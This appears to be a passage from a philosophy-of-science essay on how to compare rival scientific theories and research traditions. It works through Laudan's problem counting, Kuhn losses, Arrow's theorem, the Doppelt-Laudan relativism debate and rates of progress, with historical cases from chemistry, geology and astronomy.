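Scorzato first has to rule out theories that look concise only because of their notation. Anyone could pack all the equations of physics into one symbol, Ξ, and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. He requires a theory to refer to quantities that we can measure as a single value with a margin of error. Ξ fails this test because a small margin of error in an ordinary quantity can turn into several separate ranges of Ξ.

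This is an ingenious answer to the problem of notation, but it doesn't settle how to treat a Kuhn loss. If the new theory is more accurate about weights and less accurate about qualities, we have to combine the two measures of accuracy to say whether it is more accurate overall. If we keep them separate, the new theory is not a Pareto improvement because of the loss.

### Better by everyone's standards

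Larry Laudan and the historian of science Rachel Laudan suggested a less demanding comparison in *Dominance and the disunity of method* (1989). They argued that scientists in a field do not all judge theories by the same standards, and that these differences explain why scientists disagree and why some take up a new idea before others. Scientists eventually agree when one theory becomes dominant, meaning that it is better than its rivals by every standard in use.

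A new theory can dominate an old one despite Kuhn losses. Suppose three scientists in the running example give a lost problem weights of 1, 1.5 and 2. They disagree about how far ahead the new theory is, but all of them put it ahead because their weights are below 2.5. The new theory therefore dominates, although it has lost two answers. If a fourth scientist with a weight of 3 joins them, the new theory no longer dominates. Comparison by inclusion requires the same ranking under all possible weights, whereas dominance requires it only under the weights that people in the field actually use.

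The Laudans illustrated their model with continental drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* recounts that history. Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined, because their coastlines, rocks and fossils matched. Most geologists rejected the idea, mainly because the forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it.

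Lava records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and that field reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads from a ridge, as Hess proposed, it should therefore have matching magnetic stripes on both sides. In 1966 Walter Pitman presented measurements from the Pacific that showed this pattern, and by the spring of 1967 American geologists were rapidly changing their minds.

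The shift to plate tectonics could be a case of dominance, where the new theory is better by everyone's standards. A geologist who mainly wanted one hypothesis to explain many kinds of facts had some reason to favour drift early on, while one who wanted a successful surprising prediction had to wait until the 1960s. But Kaiser's *Philosophers Adrift* (1993) argues that the episode does not fit the Laudans' model and that a closer look at the history weakens the model. The geologist Ursula Marvin, who wrote a history of the change in 1973, described a bandwagon effect and suggested that supporters had partly ignored facts that were difficult for the new theory. If she was right, geologists may have agreed before plate tectonics was better by everyone's standards.

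### Arrow's theorem and three or more theories

When no theory is dominant, we might try to combine the standards into one overall ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy four conditions that each seem reasonable. Okasha applies the theorem to science by treating each quality of a theory, such as accuracy or simplicity, as a voter that ranks the theories.

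Arrow's conditions then become requirements on a rule for ranking theories. The rule must give an overall ranking however the separate qualities rank the theories. A theory that is better in every quality must be better overall. The overall order of two theories must depend only on how the qualities rank those two against each other. No single quality may always decide the overall ranking.

Suppose we compare theories by majority vote among the criteria, and three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on simplicity; and C, A, B on scope. A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each theory loses to another, so majority voting gives no overall ranking. Arrow proved that every other rule also violates at least one of the conditions.

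The theorem doesn't apply to the running example, because there are only two theories, and a majority vote between two theories satisfies all four conditions. Okasha replies that many scientific choices involve more than two. Climate researchers compare numerous models, for instance, and someone who finds that two things tend to occur together has to consider whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

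One could let accuracy decide every case and use simplicity only to break ties. Some empiricists might accept this, even though it means giving up the condition that no single quality may always decide. Okasha objects that measurements contain errors, so the theory that fits the measurements most closely may partly be fitting the errors.

He finds a more promising way around Arrow's theorem in the work of another economist, Amartya Sen. The theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings, with no information about how much better one option is than another. Sen showed that a rule can meet Arrow's conditions if it receives more than rankings. Information about how strongly each voter prefers one option to another is enough only if those strengths can be compared between voters.

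Statisticians sometimes have that kind of information about hypotheses. The Akaike criterion, a rule for choosing which curve to draw through a set of measurements, gives each hypothesis a score for its fit and subtracts one point for each adjustable number it contains. A straight line has two such numbers and a parabola has three. If their fit scores are −10 and −9.5, the line gets −12 and the parabola −12.5, so the line ranks higher. The parabola's extra complexity would be justified only if it improved the fit by more than one point.

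Counting solved problems escapes the theorem in another way. Suppose each problem, rather than each quality, is a voter. A problem can only divide theories into those that solve it and those that don't, so the rankings that produced the circle above cannot occur. If A solves more problems than B, and B more than C, then A solves more than C. The count doesn't meet the theorem's requirement to handle every conceivable set of rankings, but it doesn't need to. Conceptual problems are harder to count this way because often we can say only that one theory is clearer than another, and comparisons of this kind cause the trouble in Arrow's theorem.

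Still, avoiding Arrow's result doesn't determine which weights to use. Equal weights satisfy the other three conditions, but so do almost any other fixed weights, as long as no single problem outweighs all the rest together. Okasha similarly concludes that Sen's approach can give us an acceptable rule but may leave us with Kuhn's difficulty of having too many.

According to Cosstick in *Helpful Scientific Rationality*, much of the later work on this question has looked for other ways to avoid Okasha's conclusion. Bradley (2013) argues in *Rational theory choice* that we can do so by taking a more nuanced view of what rationality requires. For example, if rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, scientists can leave two theories unranked when each is better in some respect. That seems sensible, but it would leave many theories with Kuhn losses unranked.

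### Progress as more useful ways of working

Shan proposes to stop weighing problems. He holds that science progresses if and only if scientists propose more useful "exemplary practices", which are particular ways of defining and solving problems, including the concepts and experiments involved. A practice is useful if other people can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and finding new ones in different areas.

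Shan's main case is early genetics. In 1866 Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea hybrids, in which he distinguished dominant characters from recessive ones. Around 1900 Carl Correns repeated Mendel's way of working and accepted it, and Hugo de Vries applied it successfully to several other plants. W. F. R. Weldon could not reproduce Mendel's way of telling dominant characters from recessive ones. He and Karl Pearson, who studied heredity statistically, doubted that the approach would be useful. Shan points out that even Mendel's supporters stated his laws differently. He thinks they shared a way of working rather than a theory.

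Shan's account gives credit for discovering good new problems, which Laudan's formula leaves out. In the formula, a new problem adds nothing to a theory's score until somebody solves it, but Mendel's work was valuable partly because it gave others so many new questions to investigate. Shan's account may be too narrow in another respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bird and Dellsén object that the discovery of X-rays and some applications of Newton's mechanics were progress without involving any new exemplary practice.

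Shan says his idea of usefulness is qualitative, so nobody needs to calculate the number and importance of problems. But to judge progress, he asks whether a practice offers a more reliable framework and "more novel and testable problems across more areas". These are comparisons of amount, and they can conflict. Pearson's statistical methods were repeatable too, and researchers in many other fields took them up. If Mendel's approach raised more new problems about heredity while Pearson's spread to more fields, we can't say which was more useful without deciding how much each achievement matters.

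Shan could reply that both were useful and that proposing either was progress. That is plausible for genetics, which later used both. The reply is less plausible when scientists give up one practice for another. Suppose a new practice solves the five gained problems in the running example, and the field abandons an older one that solved the two lost problems. If progress requires only that someone propose a useful new practice, this is progress however much was lost. If it requires the field's ways of working to be more useful overall than before, we again have to weigh the five gains against the two losses.

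Shan says that usefulness also depends on the community. Mendel's supporters, led by William Bateson, found his approach useful for studying heredity, while Weldon and Pearson did not. Shan thinks that Weldon and Pearson overlooked the progress that Mendel's approach had made, but to say so he has to judge its usefulness by standards other than theirs.

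## Choosing whose list of problems to use

Laudan's count has the same difficulty as Shan's account whenever two groups of scientists want different things from their subject. Phlogiston chemists thought a good theory should explain why metals are alike, but most nineteenth-century chemists did not. In the running example, the new theory leads by six when the list includes every problem either theory solves. Each side could object that some of those problems don't belong on the list.

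Kuhn thought that such disagreements are normal when one paradigm replaces another, and he treated them as part of incommensurability, a term from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn stressed that we can still compare the two. For example, the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side. Paradigms without a perfect common measure may likewise allow a useful count, depending on what they don't share.

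### Different concepts, problems and standards

Paradigms can divide the world into different kinds of things. Ptolemy counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun or moon. Kuhn later argued that two kinds in one classification can't overlap unless one contains the other, so an astronomer can't add Ptolemy's category of planets to Copernicus's scheme and use both.

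People with different concepts may list different problems. "Explain the motion of each planet" sets seven problems for Ptolemy (the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn) and six for Copernicus. But both could have listed the apparent paths of Ptolemy's seven bodies across the sky without calling any of them a planet. A difference in concepts prevents a count only when nobody can restate the problems in words both sides accept.

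Laudan agreed with Kuhn that scientists often can't fully translate one theory into the language of its rival, but he thought philosophers had made too much of this. A full translation would be enough to make two theories comparable, but it isn't necessary.

Some of Kuhn's early critics, including Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere, took him to mean that supporters of rival paradigms can't understand each other at all. They objected that people with no subject in common have nothing to disagree about. In his article on scientific revolutions for Macmillan's *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2006), Gerald Doppelt explains that, on this reading of Kuhn, a change of paradigm would be no different from physicists leaving physics to become neuroscientists.

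A disagreement about problems is harder to get around, because both sides may understand a question and still disagree about whether a theory has to answer it. Kuhn's example is the cause of gravity. Aristotle and Descartes had each offered a cause, but Newton's theory only described the force, and many of his contemporaries rejected it for that reason. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost all physicists accepted gravity as a basic property of matter. In the twentieth century, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained gravity.

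The same dispute can also be about standards of explanation. Descartes's followers, who explained all motion by pushing, could complain that Newton had left gravity unexplained, or go further and say that he had not properly explained anything he attributed to gravity.

The two complaints reduce the new theory's lead by different amounts. Suppose three of the five gains in the running example rely on gravity. If a critic adds the cause of gravity to the list as a third loss, the lead falls from 6 to 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. If the critic instead rejects those three solutions, two gains and two losses remain, and the lead falls to 0.

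Two sides that use different concepts can therefore usually still count Kuhn losses. They can also count them when they disagree about problems and standards, but they may then get different results.

### Doppelt's argument

Doppelt based his 1978 defence of Kuhn on problems and standards, and in 1981 he turned to Laudan's book. Foulks, in *An analysis of Doppelt's defense of Kuhnian relativism* (1991), explains that Doppelt conceded to Kuhn's critics that supporters of rival paradigms must be able to communicate and must share some data and problems. But Doppelt didn't think these supporters agreed enough about which problems are fundamental, or about what makes an explanation adequate, to settle which paradigm is better.

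Doppelt's main example is chemistry. Phlogiston chemists had explained the qualities of substances, while Lavoisier and later John Dalton, who introduced the modern atomic theory, solved many problems about the weights and proportions in which substances combine. Doppelt says both groups wanted theories that bring many facts under one explanation, but they disagreed about which facts needed explaining.

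To show that the new chemistry was better by counting solved problems, we first have to decide how many problems about qualities and how many about weights to list. If we list mostly problems about weights, the new chemistry will have solved more of them. But a phlogiston chemist could fairly complain that we had assumed from the start that chemistry is mainly about weights, which is what he disputes.

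Kuhn raised the same difficulty in 1962. No paradigm solves all the problems it defines, and no two paradigms leave all the same problems unsolved. People who argue about paradigms therefore have to ask, in Kuhn's words, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" He thought they could answer this question only by appealing to values from outside normal science.

Doppelt calls the resulting view moderate relativism. Supporters of both paradigms have good reasons, but equally rational scientists can weigh them differently, so a new paradigm may win even though it was no more rational to accept than the old one. This is much weaker than saying that any theory is as good as any other, and it doesn't depend on the two sides misunderstanding each other.

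### The running example on four lists

Suppose that each side in the running example lists only the problems its own theory solves. The old theory's list has ten problems and the new theory's has thirteen. Eight problems appear on both lists, and the combined list has fifteen. With equal weights and no conceptual problems, the scores are as follows:

| List | Problems | New theory | Old theory | New minus old |
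|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory's list | 10 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 | −4 |
| Problems both recognise | 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 0 |
| Combined list | 15 | 13 − 2 = 11 | 10 − 5 = 5 | +6 |
| New theory's list | 13 | 13 − 0 = 13 | 8 − 5 = 3 | +10 |

Everyone agrees about which problems each theory solves, but each theory does better than its rival when judged by its own list of problems. Kuhn expected a similar result, writing that each paradigm turns out to more or less meet its own criteria and to fall short of a few of its opponent's.

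We could have named the winner on either theory's list without counting. With L losses and G gains, the new theory's lead is −2L on the old theory's list and 2G on its own, so each theory wins on its own list if it solves even one problem that the other doesn't. To weigh gains against losses, we have to use the combined list.

The list of problems that both sides recognise seems the fairest to use. In this example it can only produce a tie, because both theories solve every problem on it, but that is because the example is too simple. Real scientists also recognise problems that their own theory hasn't solved, so one theory can solve more of the problems on a list that both sides accept.

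### What rivals already agree on

Laudan began his defence by arguing that rival traditions in the same field recognise many of the same problems, and that scientists can describe these problems without relying on either tradition's theories.

For example, anyone could ask what happens when hydrogen burns, whether or not they believed in phlogiston. According to Kuhn, the burning of hydrogen was a strong argument for phlogiston and against Lavoisier until chemists discovered that water is a compound. Lavoisier could then explain that hydrogen combines with oxygen to form water, which solved a problem his opponents had chosen because it was awkward for him.

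Lavoisier could not solve every problem that phlogiston chemists raised. They pointed to a combustible gas that they could prepare from carbon, and most chemists had accepted the oxygen theory before it could explain this gas.

The gain in weight during burning is harder to classify. Doppelt writes that phlogiston chemists tried seriously to explain it and failed, whereas Koertge thought that most of them saw nothing that needed explaining. Both could be right if only a minority worried about it. We would then have to decide whether a problem belongs on a community's list when only some of its members recognise it.

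Suppose that the old theory's supporters accept g of the five gains as problems that their own theory ought to solve. They add these to their list of ten, and the new theory's lead on that list becomes

2 × (g − 2)

If g is 0, the lead is −4, as in the table. If g is 2, the theories tie, and if g is 3, the new theory leads by 2. It can therefore win on its opponents' own list without recovering either of the lost answers. This is about the strongest result a count across paradigms can give, because the losing side can't complain that someone chose the list to suit the winner.

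Doppelt based another objection on Laudan's own rule that a problem becomes more important when rival theories solve it. Earlier chemists had hardly considered most of the problems that Lavoisier and Dalton solved. Doppelt argued that, under this rule, those problems should have counted for less than the chemists of the time thought, and for too little to justify the revolution.

The objection seems to be about one of Laudan's rules for judging how important a problem is, rather than about counting in general. It is also odd to give a theory less credit because it answered questions nobody else had thought to ask.

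### Aims, methods and theories

Laudan's other defence, which he had already given to Koertge, was that the best method available at the time should settle a dispute. Doppelt doubted that this removes the difficulty. If we judge which method is best by the standards of the period, and two camps in that period have different standards, we still have to choose between the camps.

Laudan gave a fuller answer in *Science and Values* (1984), where he distinguished disagreements about theories, methods and aims. *"Relativism, naturalism and reticulation" (1987) e os elementos desta análise* (Bassani, 2025) describes the two views Laudan opposed. On the hierarchical view, which Laudan attributed to Popper and the logical empiricists, scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to their methods, which they choose to suit their aims. If their aims differ, they have nothing further to appeal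 to. On the holist view, which Laudan attributed to Kuhn, theories, methods and aims all change together in a revolution, so the two sides have no agreed starting point.

Laudan thought that scientists usually change their aims, methods or theories one at a time and can use whatever they still agree on to correct the rest. He called this the reticulated model because the three are connected like a net, with none ranked above the others.

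Doctors, for example, used to test a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they improved. Then they learned that some patients improve just because they expect to, so they began to hide from patients whether they were getting the drug or a dummy pill. Their aim was still to find out which drugs work, but a factual discovery had shown them that their old method was a poor way to do it.

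Doppelt recounts one of Laudan's historical cases. Many of Newton's followers accepted only general laws drawn directly from observation, so they ruled out inferences to unobservable things. But scientists also wanted to explain electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, and the most successful theories of these relied on invisible ethers. Georges-Louis Le Sage, who held one of these theories, defended the method of hypotheses, which allows a scientist to suppose that something unobservable exists, work out what would follow, and treat the supposition as supported if observations agree.

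Le Sage argued that the method of Newton's followers was not the only route to knowledge, without rejecting that method or Newton's physics. He could also appeal to an aim that many other scientists shared. Scientists later gave up the ethers but kept a stricter version of Le Sage's method. William Whewell, for example, gave special credit to hypotheses that explain several different kinds of facts.

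The choice of standard could completely change a count. The ether theories had solved many problems by Le Sage's standard but none by the strict Newtonian standard, which rejected theories that relied on something unobservable.

### Doppelt's rejoinder

Doppelt (1986), in *Relativism and the reticulational model of scientific rationality*, replied that Laudan relied on a standard of rationality he had failed to spell out. Doppelt argued that if the standard is that aims, methods and theories should fit together, it may not determine which changes scientists should make. Bassani quotes the main passages.

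The dispute about ethers illustrates his point. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid kept the strict Newtonian standard and denied that the ether theories could be knowledge, while Le Sage kept his ether theory and argued for a broader standard. Both removed the conflict between theory and method, so we can't choose between them by consistency alone.

Bassani defends Laudan by saying that he never placed coherence above other scientific values. That seems true, but it doesn't answer Doppelt's objection, which requires only that two incompatible changes can be equally coherent, however coherence ranks among those values.

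According to Cíntora's *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, Laudan also required aims to be consistent and not utopian. Freedman explains the second condition as meaning that it is rational to give up an aim once we discover that we can't achieve it. This could help us choose a list of problems, because there would be no point in holding an unanswerable question against a theory.

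But Cíntora objects that Laudan doesn't distinguish impossible goals from difficult ones. In 1800, explaining why metals are alike may well have looked hopeless to a follower of Lavoisier. If chemists had dropped the question for that reason, they would have lost a problem that later scientists solved. Freedman reports that Doppelt and others objected instead that the rule expresses a value, so evidence alone can't justify it. Freedman has defended Laudan against this charge, but even if the defence succeeds, someone still has to decide which questions are hopeless.

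Laudan answered Doppelt in 1987. He said he had claimed only that scientists can sometimes settle disputes about aims and methods rationally, and he strongly suspected that some past changes had not been justified. Doppelt thought this made Laudan a moderate relativist, but Laudan wondered why it didn't make him a moderate rationalist instead.

He also argued that some of the standards rivals share are unambiguous. Logical consistency is one, since a theory either contradicts itself or it doesn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that all standards are interpreted to suit a paradigm, but it doesn't help much in choosing a list of problems, because a chemist can be consistent whether or not he thinks chemistry should explain the qualities of metals.

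By this point the two men's positions were closer than their labels suggest. Both accepted that scientists have sometimes changed their aims or standards without compelling reasons. They disagreed about how often this happens, which we can find out only by looking at particular cases.

Foulks concluded that Doppelt was wrong about the chemical revolution. He found that chemists had standards that didn't depend on either paradigm, such as simplicity, precision and successful prediction, and that growing evidence for the oxygen theory settled the dispute. He also found no significant loss of empirical data.

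However, chemists can lose an explanation without losing any data, as they did with the explanation of why metals are alike. The shared standards may not settle which list to use either. Two chemists can both value precision but disagree about whether precise results on weights make up for the lack of any explanation of qualities.

### When a count justifies a verdict

A count across paradigms can justify a firm verdict when the new theory leads on both sides' lists, by standards both sides accept. Time can make this easier. When the new tradition in the running example recovers both lost answers, it ties with the old theory on the old list and still leads by ten on the new one. If the old side also recognised even one of the gains as a problem, the new tradition leads on both lists. Chemistry reached a position like this in the twentieth century, which is why few people now doubt that it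 has progressed since phlogiston, whatever they think about the choice chemists faced in the 1780s.

If the two lists give opposite results, the combined list is a reasonable place to start because it keeps both sides' questions. The history of science gives some support for this. Kuhn points out that scientists later returned to the questions about gravity and about the qualities of substances, and answered them. But physicists have not resumed the search for a mechanical ether. Kuhn chose his examples to show that standards can change back, so we can't tell from them how often an abandoned question deserves another chance.

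People can also pad a combined list. Suppose the old theory's supporters add four questions that only they claim to answer, such as why each metal gives a certain temperament to people born under its planet. The new theory now has five gains and six losses, so it trails. To prevent this, we could admit a problem only if both sides can check that the fact is real and someone can explain why a theory in the field should account for it. The question about temperaments fails because there is no such fact. The question of why metals shine and bend passes because anyone can see that they do.

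Someone can always draw up a list on which their favourite theory wins, but that doesn't make the list reasonable. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, made a similar point about the American philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that people can hold on to any theory whatever the evidence. One way to do this, Quine suggested, is to change what the words mean. If there are no brick houses on Elm Street, we can still say that there are by using "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street, which has some. Laudan agreed that people can do this, but he saw no reason to think it rational. A phlogiston chemist could likewise have left every problem about weights out of his list, but he would have needed a better reason than that his theory couldn't solve them.

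Sometimes each side has a decent reason for its own list but can't persuade the other. The conclusion should then be conditional. For example, the new theory is better if chemistry is mainly about weights, but may not be if qualities matter just as much.

Anyone who publishes a count should say who drew up the list, when, and what counted as a solution. They should also name the problems they left out and explain why. For each problem, they should record which side recognised it. In the entry for metals, for example, they might write that phlogiston chemists asked why metals are alike and had an answer, while most of Lavoisier's followers neither asked nor answered the question.

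It would also help to report the result for each side's list next to the result for the combined list. In the running example, the results differ only because of seven problems (the two losses and the five gains), so readers who disagree with the verdict can check whether those seven belong on the list.

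## Comparing research traditions by their rate of progress

Even a fair list of problems puts a young research tradition at a disadvantage. Suppose an old tradition has solved 40 problems and a new one has solved 6, including 4 that the old one had solved. Laudan's measure of total effectiveness subtracts anomalies from solved problems, and a problem that only the rival has solved counts here as an anomaly. The new tradition therefore scores 6 − 36 = −30, and the old one scores 40 − 2 = 38. If scientists worked only on the tradition with the higher score, the new one would never have a chance to catch up.

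If scientists should hold theories to high standards, it is hard to see why they should ever work on a new theory that is less developed and less well tested than its rivals. Larry and Rachel Laudan called this the problem of innovation.

### Accepting one tradition and working on another

In 1977 Laudan argued that scientists make two different choices. They accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and they pursue a theory when they work on it. He thought they should accept the available theory that is most effective at solving problems, but that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals.

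The same person can accept one theory and pursue another. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when most research still pointed to excess acid as the cause. A doctor at the time could have treated patients for excess acid during the day and looked for bacteria in the laboratory in the evening. Laudan thought a scientist could even alternate between two research traditions that contradict each other.

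Laudan needed a standard for pursuit by which a new theory could beat an established one. Weakening the standards for acceptance would let more theories qualify but wouldn't change their ranking. As *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out, scientists who chose their work this way would always pursue the best-developed theories.

Laudan's standard was the rate of progress. Moser explains that Laudan distinguished it from general progress, which compares a tradition's oldest theories with its newest. Suppose an old tradition's score was 10 at the start, 50 in 1850 and 52 in 1860. A new tradition went from 0 to 10 during the 1850s. The old tradition has made more general progress (42 points against 10), but in that decade it gained 0.2 points a year while the new one gained 1. Laudan would accept the old tradition and allow scientists to pursue the new one. If both kept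 up these rates, the new one would overtake the old in 1912.

A rate based on these scores depends partly on what the rival does. If a tradition solves three new problems while its rival solves five others, the tradition's score falls by two, because the rival's five solutions become anomalies for it. A small tradition could solve problems steadily and still have a negative rate. Fischer describes the rate more simply, as the number of new problems solved per unit of time. That version is easier to use when one tradition is much larger than the other.

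### Dalton's atoms

One of Laudan's examples was John Dalton's atomic theory. The leading chemical theory of Dalton's time, the theory of elective affinities, held that each substance is attracted more strongly to some substances than to others. It had gathered support for a century and explained many reactions. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight and in simple multiples of them. For example, a given weight of carbon combines with twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide.

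The prediction gave chemists many problems to work on, because they could use the weights of elements in compounds to work out the relative weights of atoms. They had to guess how many atoms of each kind a compound contained, and Dalton assumed the simplest arrangement. He took water to be one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. Since water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, this assumption made an oxygen atom about eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. The correct figure is about sixteen, because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom.

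A chemist in 1810 could therefore have had good reason to work on atomic weights without believing Dalton was right. This case favours Laudan, as even his critic, the historian of science Robert Westman, granted.

### The first Copernicans

Westman (1981), in *Towards a Richer Model of Man*, thought Copernicus was a harder case. In 1543 Copernicus explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun, and what order the planets come in. But his account required the earth to move, which conflicted with Aristotle's physics and, he admitted, would seem absurd.

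By Laudan's rule, it was rational for sixteenth-century astronomers to pursue Copernicus's theory but irrational to accept it. Westman counted ten Copernicans between 1543 and 1600, including Kepler and Galileo, and all of them both worked on the theory and believed it. Under the rule, the most rational astronomers would be Tycho Brahe, who kept the earth still but borrowed from Copernicus, and the Jesuits who later adopted Tycho's system.

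Laudan agreed that this probably followed and saw nothing wrong with it. He knew of no good reason to accept Copernicus's system over Tycho's in the sixteenth century, so he thought accepting it then was premature. He added that he had designed his distinction between acceptance and pursuit to allow that a theory could be reasonable to pursue before it was reasonable to accept.

I think this reply succeeds as a judgement of the evidence. Westman's point about Georg Joachim Rheticus, Copernicus's first follower, is harder to answer. Rheticus worked on the theory partly because he already believed it, so accepting the theory, which Laudan considered irrational, helped lead him to pursue it, which Laudan considered rational. Westman suggested that Rheticus, who was fourteen when his father was beheaded for sorcery, may have found a substitute father in Copernicus. Laudan replied that nobody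 should accept a theory for a reason like that. But people may be unwilling to spend years on calculations for a theory they consider second best. If so, a community that followed Laudan's advice about accepting theories might have done less of the work he recommended in his advice about pursuing them.

Westman also wanted Laudan to distinguish degrees of pursuit. Most astronomers who took up Copernicus's work used parts of it, such as his model of the moon's motion, while keeping the earth at rest. Such partial use makes a tradition's rate of progress harder to calculate, because a problem solved by using Copernicus's lunar model in an earth-centred system could count towards either tradition.

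### Before there is a record

Copernicus could not have used Laudan's rule when he began, because his tradition had not yet solved anything. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that many apparent disputes over which theory is more successful are really over which is more promising. On his account, Copernicus judged that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that a fundamental change might do better.

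Fischer makes this a general objection to the rule. A tradition can show a high rate of progress only after some scientists have decided to work on it. The rule can give later scientists a reason to join them, but it doesn't explain why the first ones should have started, which was the problem of innovation.

The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt tried to fill this gap by adding signs of promise that a theory can show from the start. One is a good analogy with something scientists already understand. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with light electrons circling a heavy nucleus as planets circle the sun. The comparison suggested which quantities to investigate next, so physicists had a reason to work on the model before it had a record of solving problems.

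Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rate rule with special attention to cognitive science, which combines fields such as psychology, linguistics and computer science to study the mind. People were then arguing about whether pursuing cognitive science was rational. According to *What is Cognitive Science?* (1994), a review of her later book of the same name, she described a developing science by the commitments its researchers share, including its basic questions and its assumptions about method. A young field can have these commitments before it has many agreed solutions. Its rate of progress would then be a poor guide to its promise, and critics who rejected its questions could dispute even the solutions it did have.

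### Why a rate may not last

A tradition with a good record may still slow down. Fischer sees some sense in joining a fast-moving field, because new problems tend to appear there and some will be easy. But a fast pace can also mean that researchers are using up the easy problems. A rate calculated from past solutions doesn't show which is happening.

Particle physics shows the same difficulty in reverse. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and then searched for more than a decade without finding conclusive evidence of other new particles. This recent rate of progress is low, but Fischer points out that it can't settle whether to build a larger collider, since the new machine would reach unexplored energies.

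The result also depends on the period we choose. Particle physics looks slow if we start counting in 2013 and very successful if we start in 1950. Laudan did not say how long the period should be, so supporters and critics can each choose one that suits them.

Measuring a rate of progress also raises the difficulties of any count of problems, including how to divide them and how much each one matters. Lichtenstein notes that a programme promising to solve many new but uninteresting problems is less worth pursuing than one with a more important focus.

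### Allowing for the number of researchers

A tradition may also be slow because hardly anyone is working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) give the example of general relativity in *Rationally warranted promise*. The theory developed quickly after 1915 but stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when most physicists were working on other things. In the later 1950s the numbers of researchers and results both grew again. If a theory needed a high rate of progress to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing for those thirty years.

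Under Laudan's rule, a higher rate of progress is sufficient but not necessary to make pursuit rational, so this doesn't strictly refute the rule. But it does show that a low rate is weak evidence against a neglected tradition.

One obvious correction is to divide each tradition's rate of progress by its number of researchers. Suppose that all problems are equally important and that neither group changes size. Over ten years, tradition A solves 12 problems with 200 researchers, and tradition B solves 6 with 20.

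| | Tradition A | Tradition B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12 | 6 |
| Researchers | 200 | 20 |
| Researcher-years | 2,000 | 200 |
| Problems solved per year | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Problems solved per 1,000 researcher-years | 6 | 30 |

A solves twice as many problems per year as B, while B solves five times as many per researcher-year. Both figures are correct. The yearly rate shows which tradition has been producing most of the new solutions. The rate per researcher-year accounts for the average work behind each solution, so it is a fairer way to compare a small group's record with a large one's.

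Counting researcher-years leaves out other costs, such as instruments. Suppose each researcher in A costs £100,000 a year, and each one in B costs £600,000 because B needs expensive instruments. A has then spent £200 million, or about £16.7 million per problem solved, and B has spent £120 million, or £20 million per problem. B still solves five times as many problems per researcher-year, but each solution costs slightly less in A.

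B's rate is also less certain because it is based on so few problems. One more solution would raise B's rate from 30 to 35 per 1,000 researcher-years, but A's only from 6 to 6.5.

### Where the next researcher should go

Someone deciding which tradition to join or fund needs to know what one more researcher would add. Neither rate measures this, because both describe the work of everyone already in the tradition.

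For example, suppose B would have solved five of its six problems with only ten researchers, so the other ten added one solution in 100 researcher-years. Suppose also that A would have solved ten of its twelve problems with 190 researchers, so its last ten added two solutions, also in 100 researcher-years. Expanding A was then the better use of ten people, even though B's average per researcher was five times as high. B may have had only a few problems that were ready to be solved, or its first ten researchers may have been unusually good.

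B might instead be too small to run an important experiment, in which case ten more researchers would let it solve several problems at once. We can't tell from the totals, which don't show what each tradition would have done with a different number of researchers. Even if we knew what the last ten had added, the next ten might add more or less.

### Weighing expected gains against costs

Duerr and Fischer propose to judge promise by looking ahead. They take the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that there are far more hypotheses than anyone has the time, energy or money to test. In Fischer's notation, the pursuit-worthiness of a project R is

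PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

Here C(R) is the project's cost. EEG(R) is its expected epistemic gain, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the value of what scientists might learn from it.

Suppose adding ten researchers to either tradition, A or B, would cost 3 units. In A they would have a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem worth 4 units, so the expected gain is 3.6, or 0.6 after subtracting the cost. In B they would have a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem worth 8 units, so the expected gain is 4, or 1 after subtracting the cost. If the researchers would learn nothing from failure, B is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 45 per cent.

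Scientists can learn a good deal from failure, however. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A record of solved problems would not show the advantage of learning from either result, but an estimate of expected gain can include it.

This approach can also recommend a tradition that has no record, and it needn't penalise one for having few researchers. But it requires figures that scientists seldom have. Fischer acknowledges that gains and costs may have no common unit, and that in basic research nobody may know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. In the example, the choice changes if B's chance of success is 40 per cent instead of 50, and probably nobody could estimate it that precisely.

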